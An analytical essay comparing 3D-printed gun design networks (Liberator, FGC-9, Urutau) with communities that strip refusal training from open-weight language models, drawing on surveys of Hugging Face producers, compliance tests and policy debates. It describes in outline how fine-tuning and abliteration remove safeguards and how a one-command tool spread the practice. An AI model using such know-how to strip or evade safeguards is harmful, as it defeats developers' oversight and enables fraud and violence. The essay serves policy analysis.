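# What printed-gun design networks suggest about communities that remove safeguards from open-weight AI models

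## What printed-gun designers and makers of stripped models do

A printed gun is a firearm whose frame or other major parts are made with a 3D printer, which builds objects from digital files by laying down thin layers of plastic. Since 2013, loosely organized volunteers, many of them pseudonymous, have designed and tested such guns and shared the files. Governments, courts and internet companies have responded with takedowns, lawsuits, account bans and arrests, but the files still circulate. Some AI companies publish the finished parameters of their language models so that anyone can download and run the models. A different set of volunteers alters these models until they no longer refuse harmful requests, then republishes them. The makers call the results "uncensored" or "abliterated" models; a plainer name is "stripped models".

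On the surface, designing printed guns and stripping AI models are similar activities, in which amateurs share free files meant to get around a restriction, mostly on sites that belong to someone else. Authorities have had more than a decade to try the obvious remedies on printed guns, while the stripping of AI models is much newer. If the two work the same way, the gun record gives some idea of what makers of stripped models will do when a host deletes their files and which measures are likely to be wasted effort, but the record will mislead if the two differ in a way that matters.

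### From the Liberator to the Gatalog

The American Cody Wilson founded the group Defense Distributed in 2012 and crowdfunded it, according to Miotto (2021), in *The Role of Online Communities in Supporting 3D-Printed Firearms*. In May 2013 the group released files for the Liberator, a plastic single-shot pistol. *Behind the Mask* (Basra, 2023), a study of a later designer, describes the Liberator as unreliable and prone to disintegrating when fired. Even an unreliable gun served Wilson's political aim, which was to show that gun control was futile once anyone with an internet connection could make a firearm at home. Within about a week, Reason reported, the US State Department had moved to get the files off DEFCAD, Defense Distributed's own file-sharing site.

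Other groups took up the design work. One of them, FOSSCAD, kept a shared repository of designs on GitHub, a site where programmers store and edit code together. The Outline found designs for pistols, rifles and even grenades there. FOSSCAD's members treated a gun roughly as programmers treat open-source software, as something strangers could take over and improve. GIFCT (2023), an industry forum against terrorist use of the internet, lists FOSSCAD among the groups with thousands of followers.

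The most influential group, Deterrence Dispensed, began with a complaint about a design. In September 2018 Jacob Duygu, a German later known as JStark1809, told Wilson on Twitter that a rifle model on DEFCAD was useless, and Wilson told him to fix it. That same month police arrested Wilson on a charge unrelated to guns, and DEFCAD was already suffering long outages. Duygu began leaving messages under designs on the site and writing to people who might join him. The resulting network's name was a play on Defense Distributed. It had almost 1,000 users by August 2019 and more than 18,000 by 2023, though Basra warns that not all of them design, make or use guns. Its developers kept their names and locations from one another, and one of them explained that none depended on the others.

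In March 2020 the network released the FGC-9, a semi-automatic carbine that fires pistol ammunition. The initials stand for "Fuck Gun Control." Duygu led the design, which took more than a year and drew on other people's work. It started from an earlier printed gun by a designer called Derwood, and "Ivan the Troll," another member of Deterrence Dispensed, adapted a FOSSCAD member's technique for the barrel. The files came with step-by-step instructions that a novice could follow, which earlier releases had lacked. Duygu died in the summer of 2021, two days after German police released him from questioning, and the network carried on without him.

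By then Deterrence Dispensed was already publishing under another name, the Gatalog. According to GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, the older group has evolved into a wider community that uses the Gatalog as its platform for designs. All3DP's *3D Printed Guns* says the scene now runs largely independently of any single organization. That is probably true of the members but less true of the leadership. *Lawsuits, Rivalries, and Trolls* (Basra, 2024) draws on court files to describe a registered nonprofit corporation, Gatalog Foundation Inc., with three directors, two of whom also hold posts in other gun-related businesses. The Gatalog is free to use, while DEFCAD admits only US citizens and residents who pay a yearly fee. The two camps accuse each other of profiteering.

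Most people in the printed-gun community seem to be there because they enjoy making things. Reason's *3d printed guns are getting good* (2026) describes the community as dominated by hobbyists who love the craft, and one interviewee mentions people who specialize in cloning guns from video games. The leading figures have generally wanted more than that. Duygu, for example, first wanted a gun for himself but came to want everyone in the world to be able to make one.

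### Regulated parts and parts kits

Gun laws control only certain parts, and which parts they control determines what a home builder has to make himself. US federal law treats the frame or receiver, the part that houses the firing mechanism, as the firearm, and Americans can buy most of the other parts without a background check. European law also regulates barrels and bolts, as Duygu discovered when he tried to build a rifle. In 2018 he asked online where in the European Union he could buy the two parts. He considered smuggling a barrel in from the United States but gave up the idea for fear of prison.

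This is why the same technology led to different guns on the two sides of the Atlantic. Everytown's *Printing Violence* (2025), a paper by an American gun-control group, sorts printed guns into three categories:

- A **parts-kit completion** has a printed frame and factory-made parts for everything else. It is the most common kind in the United States.
- A **hybrid** has mostly printed parts, and the builder makes the remainder from general hardware that no country regulates as gun parts. The FGC-9 is a hybrid, about one-fifth metal.
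- A **fully printed gun**, such as the Liberator, is plastic except for trifles like a nail.

Designs that need no controlled parts matter most where guns are hardest to get. An American who can legally own a firearm gains little from a hybrid beyond the interest of building it, because he can buy a better gun in a shop. German and British law controls access to the parts that are hard to make, and a design that needs none of those parts bypasses that control entirely. Duygu designed the FGC-9 with that in mind.

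A gun built from a parts kit differs from a printed gun in where its frame comes from, although the press tends to call both "ghost guns," meaning guns without serial numbers. A retailer sells the kit as a set of nearly finished parts, which the buyer completes and assembles at home. The supply depends on companies that hold stock and take payments, and regulators know where to find them. Everytown reports that regulatory pressure has sharply reduced the supply of kits in the United States, and that frame printing has accelerated among people who want to make their own guns. Printing a frame takes a file, some plastic and a printer, and reliable printers now start at about $250. The two kinds of gun overlap, because a person can print the frame and order everything else.

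Police in California recovered 26 ghost guns at crime scenes in 2015 and more than 12,000 in 2021, according to Reason's article on printed guns. Ghost guns include guns made from kits, so the figures don't show how many were printed, and kits could account for much of the rise.

### Open weights and trained refusal

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. The developer of a closed model keeps this file on its own computers, and users send requests over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download the file, run it and alter it. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's R1 are well-known examples. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes open-weight models from ordinary open-source software because their developers generally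 withhold the training code and data, and some licenses restrict use. It estimated in February 2026 that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones.

People have good reasons to want a model's weights. The NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, points out that a hospital or a bank can run the model on its own machines without sending data to anyone. But the developer cannot see what people do with a model they run themselves.

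In the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing, and it learns whatever that writing contains, including chemistry and fraud. Developers train it to refuse requests afterwards. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) describes the two most common methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the developer adjusts the first model toward answers that the second one scores highly. Direct preference optimization uses no second model and adjusts the weights directly from examples of preferred and rejected answers. If the preferred answer to a harmful request is a refusal, the model acquires a tendency to refuse.

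In an open-weight model, "safeguards" means that learned tendency. A company that runs a closed model usually adds separate filters, which are programs that inspect the model's inputs and outputs. Those filters stay with the company, so someone who runs downloaded weights at home has only the safeguards trained into the weights.

Anyone who has a model's weights can train or edit out its tendency to refuse requests, because the weights that produce refusals are no more protected than the rest. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. It can adapt a model to legal drafting or a minority language, but it can also teach the model to comply with any request. Abliteration changes the weights directly, without retraining. It relies on the finding that refusal corresponds to an identifiable pattern in the model's internal workings, which an editor can suppress.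 According to the research that Sokhansanj surveys, neither method does much damage to the model's general ability.

Sokhansanj also tested how well such removal works. He put unsafe requests, on subjects such as election disinformation and criminal instruction, to 20 stripped models. They complied with 80.0 percent on average, compared with 19.2 percent for unmodified models. Model size made little difference. The test measured compliance, and a model can comply with a request but give a wrong or useless answer. Compliance rates therefore do not show how much a stripped model adds to a person's ability to do harm beyond what ordinary sources already give (its uplift).

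A stripped model also differs from a jailbreak, though newspapers often confuse the two. A jailbreak is a request worded to get a model to answer against its training. It leaves the model unchanged, and a provider who learns of the trick can often block it. Stripping permanently changes the model file, and every copy of that file carries the change.

Most fine-tuning has nothing to do with removing safeguards. Producers strip models using a method that thousands of people use at work. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) traced downloads from Hugging Face, the largest host of open models, and found that models made by supervised fine-tuning, the ordinary kind that trains on example answers, accounted for 21 percent of them, more than any other type of derived model.

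### Producers, redistributors and the services they use

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) gives the fullest account of who does what. It distinguishes producers, who remove a model's safeguards and publish the result, from redistributors, who convert someone else's stripped model into smaller or more convenient formats and republish it. 10a Labs counted at least 1,055 producers and 1,011 redistributors on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. Only 24 percent of the producers also redistributed, and the firm saw no sign that the two groups coordinate. The counts are uncertain because a single language model sorted the repositories and no human checked a sample. The division of labor is easier to trust because the two roles produce visibly different files.

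Redistributors determine who can use a model by compressing it to run on ordinary computers. A model with eight billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes when stored at 16 bits each. At four bits each it takes up about four gigabytes, which fits in an ordinary laptop's memory. This compression causes some loss of accuracy, usually not enough to matter for everyday purposes. A redistributor doesn't need to have an opinion about refusals. One of the largest on 10a Labs' list has converted more than 26,000 models, and only 6 percent of its output is stripped models. Another, which deals mostly in stripped models, takes requests from the public.

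Next, application builders write programs that use stripped models. General-purpose chatbots make up 37 percent of the applications that 10a Labs found; cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs account for 16 percent each. Least is known about the users, because a model on a private computer needs no internet connection and sends no record of its use to anyone. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a public-radio report, collected anecdotes. Some people make pornography with stripped models, and a member of a cybercrime forum recommended a stripping tool to someone who wanted to place scam calls. Security researchers and police also have legitimate uses for stripped models.

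Most producers and redistributors can fairly be called "volunteers," but some money is involved. One company that sells access to AI models commissioned a stripped model from an established producer, and hobbyist redistributors then repackaged it as they would any other. The printed-gun movement also has a commercial side. Basra describes a business, run by prominent figures in the movement, that sells parts kits for printed guns under the label "windchimes."

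Printed-gun designers and makers of stripped models both depend on services that other people built for ordinary purposes. Model hosts, chiefly Hugging Face, store the files and give each model a public page. Registries such as Ollama let software fetch a ready-to-run model by name, so an application builder can add one with a single command. Code hosts, mainly GitHub, store the stripping tools and the applications, and FOSSCAD once kept its gun designs on GitHub as well. Gun designers use mainstream platforms but have also built their own archives. Makers of stripped models mostly haven't needed to, and they publish openly on the same sites as the companies whose models they alter.

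The two crafts also differ in what the maker contributes. A gun designer has to devise a mechanism that works, and then somebody has to build it. Someone who makes a stripped model starts with a working model, which may have cost its developer a great deal of money to train, and removes its safeguards.

### Two literatures that rarely meet

Two searches of the research literature turned up no study that directly tests the comparison between printed guns and stripped models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) instead compares open weights to encryption, since both circulate as files anyone can copy, and contrasts them with centrifuges. The evidence for the gun comparison therefore has to come from two separate bodies of work.

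The gun literature comes largely from terrorism researchers and campaigners, and it covers people and their motives in detail. Basra identified Duygu as the author of more than 700 anonymous posts and reconstructed his politics from them. But because these researchers look for extremists, the hobbyist who prints one pistol and puts it in a drawer hardly appears. The AI literature is newer and mostly the work of computer scientists. *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, published in August 2025, examines the use of stripped models to run criminal services and describes itself as the first systematic study of such models. Studies like this can count thousands of files but report very little about the people who run them. The gun evidence consists mainly of seizures, court cases and designers' own words, while the AI evidence consists mainly of repositories and downloads, so figures from one seldom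 have a counterpart in the other.

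## The argument from gun files to model weights

The case for learning from printed guns rests on an argument with four premises:

1. In both cases the dangerous thing is a file, and copying a file costs almost nothing.
2. In both cases the makers are numerous, often pseudonymous and spread over several countries.
3. Takedowns and prosecutions did not end the availability of gun files.
4. They failed because copying was so cheap and the makers were so many and so scattered.

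Therefore stripped models will also stay available, whatever hosts and governments do to remove them.

The conclusion treats two predictions as one: that stripped models already on the internet will remain downloadable somewhere, and that volunteers will keep stripping each new generation of models. The ease of copying files is a good reason to expect the first but a much weaker reason to expect the second, because somebody has to release a model before anyone can strip it.

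### The files, the makers and the outcome

Gun files and model weights are both easy to copy, but calling the file "the dangerous thing" suits models better than guns. Von Sohsten notes in *Is Code Protected Speech?* that anyone with a consumer-grade printer can turn a design into a working firearm within hours. That still takes a printer, materials and time, whereas a model stripped of its safeguards is a finished product as soon as someone downloads it.

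The claim about the makers is true of their number but looks shakier when measured by their output. Of the 1,055 producers that 10a Labs counted, 61 percent published a single stripped model, while 22 accounts made 31 percent of all the originals. Redistribution is more concentrated, with three accounts responsible for 52 percent of the 8,164 compressed copies. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found the same pattern in downloads, over 60 percent of which went to the top 5 percent of providers. A host that closed a few accounts could therefore disrupt much of the supply, at least for a while. The second-largest redistributor on 10a Labs' list has disappeared from Hugging Face since the firm collected its data. Either the owner or Hugging Face may have deleted the account.

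Makers of stripped models also hide less than gun designers do. One of the three big redistributors is a student in Cyprus who does little to hide it, and the developer of a popular stripping tool gave the American public radio network NPR an interview under his own name. They have had little reason to hide so far. If governments began to prosecute them, some would presumably stop and others would conceal their identities, but the gun record can't show what share would do each.

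Even the number of stripped models depends on how they are counted. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* identified 11,598 by tracing which models and datasets descended from which, while 10a Labs found 3,471 originals by searching for keywords. The most downloaded model that *Consiglieres in the Shadow* names, with over 19 million downloads, came from the French company Mistral, which released it without refusal training, so no volunteer had to strip it.

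Gun files are still easy to find after more than a decade of takedowns and prosecutions. AI has had one small test of such efforts. Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to approved applicants, but somebody leaked the weights on March 3, 2023. According to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Meta at first fought to take down the copies, then on July 18 released Llama 2 with weights that anyone could download. Meta gave up for its own commercial reasons after less than five months, so the episode is weak evidence of what a longer effort would have achieved.

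### Why the gun files survived

The weakest premise is that easy copying and scattered makers caused the outcomes seen in printed-gun networks. The gun record is more or less a single case, so it is hard to separate their effects from those of everything else that was going on.

American law is an obvious rival explanation. Techdirt pointed out in *Ignorant Hysteria Over 3D Printed Guns* (2018) that nobody in the US government had argued that detectable printed guns were illegal in the United States. The State Department objected to the Liberator files under arms-export rules, because foreigners could download them. A government that lets its citizens make the gun has only a narrow legal basis for restricting the design. Publishers also claimed First Amendment protection, with mixed results. According to the gun-control litigators at Everytown Law, a federal appeals court has since held that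 many types of code get no such protection.

If speech law did help keep gun files online, it may protect model weights less. A gun designer chooses the shape of each part, and other designers can read the drawing. An automated training process produces model weights, and Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* stresses that no human writes or can read them. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, likewise treats weights as instructions for a machine, unlike source code, which programmers use to express ideas to one another. The law is unsettled, and Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it unclear whether weights are speech and would build speech protections into any licensing scheme either way. Still, an American government might have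 more legal freedom to act against models stripped of their safeguards than it had against Cody Wilson.

Perhaps nobody tried very hard to stop the files, either. In *The History of Code is Free Speech*, hoffmang9, who co-created another gun-file site, writes that the federal government eventually settled with Defense Distributed and paid some of its expenses. The settlement doesn't show that a determined effort would fail.

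Researchers wrote about Deterrence Dispensed because it lasted, so the evidence also has a selection bias. A design group that gave up after its first takedown would have left little to study, so the known groups probably make survival look easier than it was. The AI evidence has the same problem, since the disappearance of a major redistributor is known only because 10a Labs happened to have counted its files beforehand.

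The best evidence on the other side is the FGC-9. Duygu designed it in Germany, where neither gun law nor speech law gave him much protection, and it stayed in circulation after his death. But his network had members in countries with looser laws, who could go on publishing. This suggests a more modest version of the causal premise, that scattered makers are hard to suppress when at least one of them lives somewhere that tolerates the files. Stripped models meet that condition today, since the world's largest model host carries them openly. We can't tell from the history of gun files whether they would still meet it after a serious incident, because that would depend on politics.

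### Where models differ from guns

Even if easy copying and scattered makers kept the gun files available, stripped models might fare differently, because each depends on a model that somebody else paid to train. Among the stripped models whose original 10a Labs could identify, Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Mistral's models accounted for 84 percent of those of Western origin, and Alibaba's Qwen for 80 percent of those of Chinese origin. Volunteers couldn't replace these companies. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing power and China about 15 percent, according to figures that *The Open-Weight Paradox* quotes from the research group Epoch AI. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a 2026 Astral Codex Ten blog post, likewise says that people who download a model can use it but can't improve on it as a leading laboratory would.

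The supply of open-weight models could shrink for reasons unrelated to stripping. On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would cover the deployment abroad of models containing restricted technology, but would exempt internet access to models that stay on the company's computers. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) identifies the top-ranked models as the likely targets. Congress, by contrast, is advancing a bill to promote American open models, which The Star described in *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Because stripped models depend on new open-weight releases, their future supply is less certain than that of gun designs, but copies already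 in circulation would remain.

Making a gun requires physical work, which is a reason to expect more harm from models than the comparison with guns would otherwise suggest. Germany and Britain can regulate barrels, and police can seize a half-built gun. Someone who wants a stripped model to write scam messages needs no part that a government could withhold. The difference is smaller for violent crimes. NPR mentions a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack, but he would still have needed the explosives.

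File size is a serious obstacle to sharing only for the largest models. A gun design is small enough to pass around by any ordinary means, and a model that fits on a laptop is nearly as easy to share. Some 41 percent of the stripped models and copies in 10a Labs' data have between three and eight billion parameters. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, which made it the largest open-weight model ever released, according to Govrin's *Who Seeds the Intelligence, Seeds the Rules*. Even at four bits per parameter, it would take up about 1.4 terabytes, 350 times as much as an eight-billion-parameter model, and running it takes far more than a home computer. Commercial services could rent out the necessary machines, but few have done so for stripped models. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found only one stripped model among the 529 models on a large aggregation service in October 2025. The most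 capable stripped models should therefore be easier to suppress than gun files, at least until the hardware gets cheaper, which has been happening quickly. The cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, according to Stanford figures quoted in *The Open-Weight Paradox*.

Models also go out of date. A gun design from 2020 will still work in 2040 if the ammunition is still on sale, but a two-year-old language model is a poor substitute for a current one. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) noted that the gap between the best open-weight models and the best closed ones had narrowed, and Astral Codex Ten puts it at about six months. Delay is therefore more useful against models than against guns. If hosts could keep stripped versions of a new model scarce for a year, they would deny people its abilities while those abilities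 were still unusual. How much that helps depends on the crime. In hacking, attackers compete with defenders who may have newer models, so an old model becomes less useful. Fraud victims usually have no better defences than before, so a model that could write a convincing scam letter in 2024 can still write one that works now.

The use of a stripped model is harder to detect than the use of a printed gun. Police recover guns and can recognize a printed frame as evidence, but a model on a private computer leaves nothing comparable at the scene. Even lawful business use can escape notice. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy and that much of the use was hard to track. Because use is hard to detect, it is harder to punish users, and harder for a legislature to learn that it has a problem. Publication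 is easier to detect. Stripped models sit on public pages with searchable names, so a host that wanted to remove them could start by searching for those names.

Finally, open-weight models have far more ordinary uses than printed guns. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, told lawmakers that industries of all kinds benefit from them, partly through lower costs, as Dille reported in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (2026). That makes broad restrictions on open weights politically difficult, and as long as the original models are available, people can strip them. But a hospital that runs an open model on its own machines doesn't usually need one that will help with fraud, so hosts could delete stripped models without harming most of the people the trade group represents. However, 10a Labs classified only 25 percent of the applications built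 on stripped models as explicitly malicious. It classified the other 75 percent as ambiguous, meaning they could serve lawful or harmful purposes.

### Encryption software and image models

Writers on AI have more often used encryption than guns as a precedent. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) observed that AI and encryption both run on general-purpose hardware, have many legitimate uses and can protect people as well as harm them. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) recounts the American attempt to control encryption. Until 1996 the United States classed encryption products as munitions, under the same arms-export rules that the State Department later applied to the Liberator. In the mid-1990s it generally refused export licenses for software with keys longer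 than 40 bits, since longer keys are harder to crack. In 1994 the engineer Phil Karn learned that he could freely export a printed book containing encryption code but not a disk with the same code. The Justice Department investigated Phil Zimmermann for three years because PGP, his free encryption program, had reached users abroad. By June 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted more than 500 foreign companies making or distributing encryption products in nearly 70 countries, and the products were on average about as good as American ones. That September the White House dropped nearly all the limits on retail encryption.

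*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on AI export controls, says flatly that the earlier controls on encryption failed, and draws the usual lesson that governments struggle to restrict software that people can copy for free. This is mostly right, but the controls did to some extent delay the spread of strong encryption, as the government had wanted. For years American companies sold foreigners weakened versions of their products, and companies that couldn't afford to make two versions sold the weak one at home as well. If stripped models follow this precedent, controls will affect what ordinary customers get from companies much more than what a determined person can find.

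The controls also ended partly because they cost companies money. A 1998 study projected losses of $35 billion to $95 billion over five years. Software companies will lobby just as hard for open-weight models, but stripped models have no comparable industry behind them. Also, a competent programmer abroad could write strong encryption from published mathematics, whereas training a leading AI model takes enormous computing power. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* (2024) discusses whether restricting open models is more like restricting nuclear exports or more like the old bans on cryptography. The answer seems to depend on the stage. Training, like making nuclear weapons, depends on scarce machinery in a few countries, but once a developer has published the weights, people can copy and share them as they did PGP.

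The gun and encryption disputes shouldn't be counted as independent evidence, because gun publishers consciously followed the encryption campaigners. In the post on the history of code as free speech, hoffmang9 thanks the PGP team of 1996 and 1997 and promises to "make history rhyme." Reason's *3D-Printed Gun Plan Ban Raises First Amendment Issues* also treats the gun-file dispute as a revival of the encryption one. Similar arguments in the same country's courts could be expected to produce somewhat similar results.

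Image models that people have adapted to make sexual deepfakes or child abuse material are a closer match for language models, since their weights are also published and strangers alter and run them at home. They generally have far fewer parameters than language models, which makes them easier to alter and run locally, and *Uncensored AI in the Wild* adds that their spread is much harder to track. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, the MIT researcher Casper relays a finding of the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child abuse images from the internet. It found that offenders continue to choose open models because the models work offline on their own devices, where there is little chance that anyone will moderate or detect what they make. Casper thinks this is becoming one of the first areas in which AI does widespread and devastating harm. The precedent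 weakens the theory that American leniency explains everything, because child abuse images have no free-speech protection and police pursue them in most countries. It doesn't refute the theory, since most laws punish the images rather than possession of a general-purpose model that can produce them. The comparison with language models is also imperfect because a sexual deepfake harms its victim once somebody makes and shares it, while a language model's instructions for a crime do no harm until somebody follows them.

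### Treating weights like weapons

A few people have concluded that governments should regulate model weights as they regulate weapons. Lee (2025), in *Should We Treat Open-Source AI Like Digital Firearms?*, argues that weights are worse than guns in one respect, since authorities can track a firearm or revoke its owner's license but nobody can retract a released model. Lee's essay is a short forum post that found little support, but even NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter in favor of open weights, concedes that developers cannot control weights after release. If mistakes are permanent, there is a good case for requiring permission before release, as governments do with arms sales. The case gets stronger as models become more capable, and Astral Codex Ten reports that the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

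The US government has already used arms-style controls on closed models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that on June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a license to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide. The order took effect quickly because one company held the weights and could shut off access. Nobody could shut off access to a published file in the same way. Khawam argues that export controls can reduce the risks of open weights only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

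The main objection to the weapons approach is also that gun regulation works on objects. A serial number identifies one gun, and if police seize that gun its owner no longer has it, but seizing one copy of a model doesn't affect the others. Just Security expects export controls on open models to be porous and to damage American influence, and would rather decide how to release each model according to its risks. *The Open-Weight Paradox* warns that without a supervised alternative, restrictions would push people toward foreign providers and informal channels that nobody audits. Tech Policy Press calls a ban a terrible idea but sees no reason to exempt open models from rules that require developers to reduce risk. Such rules resemble product-safety law more than gun control because they apply to the developer before release, when there is still only one party to regulate.

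Astral Codex Ten objects to campaigning for a ban now, arguing that it would use up political goodwill and fail, while the first serious crime committed with an open model would bring a ban almost automatically. The author admits that progress might be too fast for a small disaster to come before a large one. The record of gun files shows another difficulty. A ban passed after the first disaster could stop the next model from coming out, but it would not remove the model that caused the disaster from the many private computers that already had it.

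## Iteration and testing by volunteers

Iteration means making a version of something, testing it and using what went wrong to improve the next version. Volunteers have done this with printed guns for more than a decade and with stripped models since about 2023. The word covers different kinds of work. Inventing a design means finding a way to do something nobody could do before. Improving it through shared testing means other people build or run it and report the faults. Automating it means software does the skilled part, so a novice gets the result without understanding why it works. Very good instructions can have a similar effect.

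A community can be good at invention but bad at testing or writing instructions. The Liberator was an invention, but Everytown considers it more of a theoretical threat than a practical one. *Blocking the Blueprint* (Veilleux-Lepage, 2024) describes today's printed guns as extremely sophisticated and reliable. Most of the progress in between came from testing and instructions, and the Urutau shows how volunteers divided that work.

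### The development of the Urutau

The Urutau is a semi-automatic carbine designed by a Brazilian who uses the pseudonym Zé Carioca. He worked on it from 2021 until its release in August 2024, although 3D Printing Industry's *Terrorism Expert Warning on New Simplified 3D Printed Gun and Manifesto* dates the start to 2019. He invented little of the basic mechanism, which resembles the FGC-9's, but he redesigned the parts so that the gun would be easier to build and need fewer things that governments control.

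Volunteers on several continents, rather than Zé Carioca himself, built and tested trial versions of the gun during the design process and reported back in closed chat rooms. Two groups, Deterrence Dispensed and Are We Cool Yet?, hosted the testing at first. When the second group's room went quiet, Zé Carioca asked its testers to move to the first group's. Are We Cool Yet? publicly distanced itself from the project a few weeks before the release. Another volunteer, known as Ryan Smith, wrote and illustrated the instructions. This division of labor lets a designer who lives where building the gun would be risky leave that work to people elsewhere.

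The test group was less closed than its members may have thought. In 2021 Swedish police arrested a 25-year-old white nationalist who was planning a terrorist attack and, according to 3D Printing Industry, found a beta version of the Urutau three years before its public release. Either he was a tester or somebody had passed him the files. A group of pseudonymous strangers has no good way of finding out who is testing its designs, even though it can find out whether they work.

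The volunteers' standards influenced what was released. A trailer had suggested that the gun could fire automatically, but the version released in 2024 could not. Zé Carioca explained that the automatic version was unreliable, that the group hadn't managed to test it to Deterrence Dispensed's standards, and that Smith refused to write instructions for it because American export rules still covered automatic weapons. In June 2025 Zé Carioca announced that he had fixed the faults and would write the instructions himself, with help from a guide to writing gun manuals that Smith had included in the original release. One volunteer's worry about the law therefore probably contributed to a delay of at least ten months, but his guide also made him easier to replace.

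The build guide, which has 105 pages and 99 steps, impressed outsiders most. Veilleux-Lepage told 3D Printing Industry that it "sets a new benchmark" for such documents. An earlier printed pistol came with bare instructions full of spelling mistakes. Füredi (2025), writing with Veilleux-Lepage in *Beyond the FGC-9*, called the Urutau much easier to build than its predecessor, and Tuccille (2025) quotes that judgment with approval in *Making the World Freer with Homemade Guns*. A terrorism researcher and a libertarian columnist each have a reason to find the gun impressive, though their reasons are opposite, and neither reports how many novices started on an Urutau and how many ended up with one that worked.

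Police in New Zealand, Australia, the United States and Brazil have since recovered complete or unfinished Urutaus, so people outside the test group have managed at least part of the work. Those with unfinished guns may have got stuck, or may have been arrested before they could finish. RSIS's *3D-Printed Firearms and Terrorism* notes that printed guns completed with factory-made parts are generally more reliable than other printed types. The Urutau has no factory-made barrel or bolt, so even a very good version may be less reliable than a gun an American hobbyist can assemble from ordered parts.

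Work on the design continued after the release. Its license lets anyone alter and republish the files, and other volunteers have published modified parts. An official update made standard a change that had been optional in the first version. According to 3D Printing Industry, members of the wider community disagree about whether to keep experimenting with new guns or refine the ones they have. Refinement probably matters more for novices, who gain little from a new mechanism that only its designer can get to work.

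Guns became easier to build partly because of better instructions and partly because printers improved. According to an analysis published by Middlebury, an American college, entry-level printers were producing high-quality prints by 2024. A beginner with the Urutau's manual and a cheap printer from 2013 would have had a much harder time. Nobody has separated the two effects, which would be difficult because the designers wrote their instructions for the printers people already had.

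### Surveying the stripped models

Nobody has followed a single stripped model from first attempt to finished product in this way. The evidence is mostly counts, so it matters how researchers counted.

10a Labs searched Hugging Face for 55 keywords, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and collected everything published by 15 accounts it already knew were prolific. This produced 17,727 candidate repositories, each the public page and files for one model or dataset. OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted them and rejected 30.3 percent as irrelevant, which left 12,360. Of these, 3,471 were original stripped models. Most of the rest were compressed copies, but there were also 547 merges, which blend a stripped model with other models, and 178 datasets for removing safeguards.

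The 30.3 percent is the share of search results that GPT-5 discarded, not its error rate. No human checked a sample, so nobody knows how often it discarded a model with its safeguards removed or kept an ordinary one. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, GPT-5 agreed with a human 99.7 percent of the time about whether a model had complied with a request, but that task only required reading an answer. Deciding from a repository's description what its owner did to a model is harder, especially when the description is two lines long.

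Keyword searches also find only the producers who advertise. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* calls finding stripped models at scale the biggest barrier to studying them. Searches miss people who strip a model for private use and may miss those who publish one under an innocent name. The survey left out Chinese hosts, private repositories and direct downloads. Because 10a Labs collected the complete output of 15 busy accounts but relied on keywords for everyone else, its figures may make production look more concentrated than it is.

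With those reservations, the survey suggests that most producers hardly iterate. The 61 percent who published a single stripped model are closer to someone who prints one gun to see if it can be done. The 22 busiest accounts averaged about 49 originals each. If anyone is improving stripped models by repeated trial, it is mostly this small group and the people who write the tools.

Producers' choices of what to work on show some sign of collective learning. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found that Microsoft's Phi models fell from 3.5 percent of stripped models to 1.4 percent after March 2025, even though Microsoft kept releasing new versions. Sokhansanj suspects that producers had found Phi's safeguards hard to remove, though Phi may also have become less popular with everybody.

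### The automated tool

Abliteration grew out of research that 10a Labs traces to a 2024 paper by Arditi and colleagues. Volunteers turned the finding into usable code, but until late 2025, producing a modified model still required programming skills and some knowledge of how language models work internally. Money was much less of an obstacle. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* cites a case in which a research team removed most of the safeguards from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200, using technology available in 2024.

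In November 2025 a developer released a tool that removes a model's safeguards with a single command. 10a Labs found 132 models made with it that month, 55.5 percent of the month's originals. In the 22 months before the release, producers published about 89 originals a month. In the four and a half months after it, they published about 338 a month, and the total number of producers grew from roughly 640 to at least 1,055.

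The timing makes it hard to doubt that the tool had a large effect, but the tool doesn't account for the whole increase. In the first quarter of 2026 it produced 54 percent of new originals. If that share held for the whole period, other methods still produced about 155 models a month, well above the old average of 89. The tool may have produced some of those too, because 21 percent of all originals carry no record of the technique and another 17 percent are labeled as abliteration without naming a tool. Production was also growing before the release, so the 22-month average understates the rate just before it. Some people who used the tool would also have used an older method to remove a model's safeguards if the tool hadn't been available.

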